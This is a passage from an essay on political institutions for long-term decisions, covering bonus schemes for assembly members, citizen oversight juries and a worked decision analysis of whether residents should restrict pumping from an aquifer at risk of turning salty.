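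John expects a long horizon to prevail for three reasons: it is the assembly's mandate, new members will hear only about the honest version of the scheme, and a legislature would abolish an obviously corrupt assembly, along with its bonuses. The last reason is weaker than it looks because it relies on elected legislators, whose short horizons the assembly is meant to correct. John also wants a special body to audit and pay members even if the assembly has been abolished. That would make honest members more confident of their bonuses, but it would also make the threat of abolition less effective at deterring corruption.

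The bonus would mostly improve motivation. A member who wants it has a reason to read the hydrologists' reports carefully and to ask for a survey of the field, and the predecessors' results might teach her something. But she could still be unable to tell which hydrologist is right about the clay. The auditors face a similar problem. If they reward good results, they may be rewarding luck. To reward reasoning that was good given what people knew at the time, they have to decide which of two hydrologists deserved more trust thirty years earlier, which is the novice/two-expert problem again. John leaves open which standard they should use.

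There is also some evidence that motivation is the smaller part of the problem. John's *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?* describes a study by Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews, who asked 1,213 Americans about a pension reform that would impose costs now to avoid larger ones later. Impatience explained little of the opposition. People opposed the reform mainly because they doubted that it would work and that later politicians would keep to it. The respondents were members of the public answering a hypothetical question, and politicians who have to win elections may differ. But if the result applies to assembly members, the bonus scheme, which nobody has yet tried, would do less for them than better evidence about the aquifer.

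### Giving panels a narrower question

Bagg would change the overseers' task instead of the hearings or the pay. He proposes citizen oversight juries, which would review particular decisions for signs that officials had favoured a private interest over the public interest. Members would serve for a few days or weeks, and service would be compulsory so that juries would not consist only of people who like politics. Advocates for each side would argue over a yes-or-no question, and the law would define in advance what the challengers had to prove. A jury might overturn a decision or send it to judges or experts for further review.

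This is a reply to premise 3, because a narrow task needs little training, and to the part of premise 6 about capture. Lobbyists can't influence who gets picked, and jurors have no career in government to protect. Bagg adds that political elites share blind spots, including a tendency to defer to expert opinion when it is overconfident. Jurors may defer less, but deference to experts can just as easily be a strength, because a jury that ignored a well-founded consensus would do harm.

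A jury of this kind could decide whether the region's water authority had granted pumping permits as a favour to farmers, but not whether an honest official had trusted the wrong hydrologist, because an honest mistake isn't capture. Bagg thinks the most serious objection to his proposal is that every extra body that can block a decision makes reform harder. In this case, the existing rules may be the ones that favour farmers. Persuasion would still matter because the jury would hear from advocates, but the evidence would include documents and payments that can often be checked.

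### The aquifer, step by step

The residents can combine several of these procedures. Before they hear either hydrologist, they ask the national geological survey to list similar aquifers where heavy pumping began decades ago and to poll every hydrologist who has worked on this one. Suppose, as before, that 12 of 40 similar aquifers turned salty. The residents then start from odds of 3 to 7 that the wells will fail.

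Suppose also that nine hydrologists did their own analyses, and five expect the wells to fail. If each is right 70 per cent of the time and they judged independently, four forecasts on each side cancel out, and the remaining forecast of failure multiplies the odds of failure by 7/3, which makes them even. This counts some evidence twice, since the hydrologists probably know about the other aquifers, but it gives the residents a rough starting point that doesn't depend on either speaker's manner.

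The two hydrologists then write a joint statement and answer questions side by side. They still disagree about whether the clay leaks, but they agree to test it with a two-year pumping trial, using monitoring wells near the shore. They put the chance that salt will rise past a stated level during the trial at 70 per cent if the clay leaks enough to ruin the towns' wells, and 10 per cent if it doesn't. A third hydrologist, chosen by lot, checks the trial's design.

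It is properly the residents' job to judge how bad each mistake would be, and they decide that ruining the wells would be twice as bad as restricting pumping needlessly. On that view, they should restrict pumping whenever the chance of failure is above one third. If they had to decide today, at even odds, they would restrict it. Counting a needless restriction as a loss of 1, their expected loss would be 0.5. The trial has two possible results.

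| Result of the trial | Chance of this result | Chance that the wells will fail | Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt rises | 40% | 88% | Restrict pumping | 0.125 |
| Salt does not rise | 60% | 25% | Allow pumping | 0.5 |

The average loss with the trial is 0.4 × 0.125 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.35, which is 0.15 less than without it. The trial is worth running if its cost and any damage from the pumping add up to less than 0.15. If the residents thought ruined wells were four times as bad as a needless restriction, they would restrict pumping whenever the chance of failure was above 20 per cent. They would then restrict it after either result, and the trial would be a waste of money.

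The residents recommend that the legislature write into law the salt level that triggers a response, and what that response must be, before the trial starts, when nobody knows whom the result will favour. Two years later, an oversight jury can check whether the salt passed that level and whether the water authority did what the law required. The bus driver could answer both questions from the records.

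The plan depends heavily on the 70 per cent figure. If seawater takes twenty years to reach the monitoring wells, salt is unlikely to rise during a two-year trial whether or not the clay leaks. The true figure would then be close to 10 per cent, and the residents would learn almost nothing from the trial. They should ask both hydrologists how far the salt would travel in two years, and have the third check the answer. If no affordable trial can detect a leak in time, the odds stay about even, and the residents should restrict pumping, by their own valuation.
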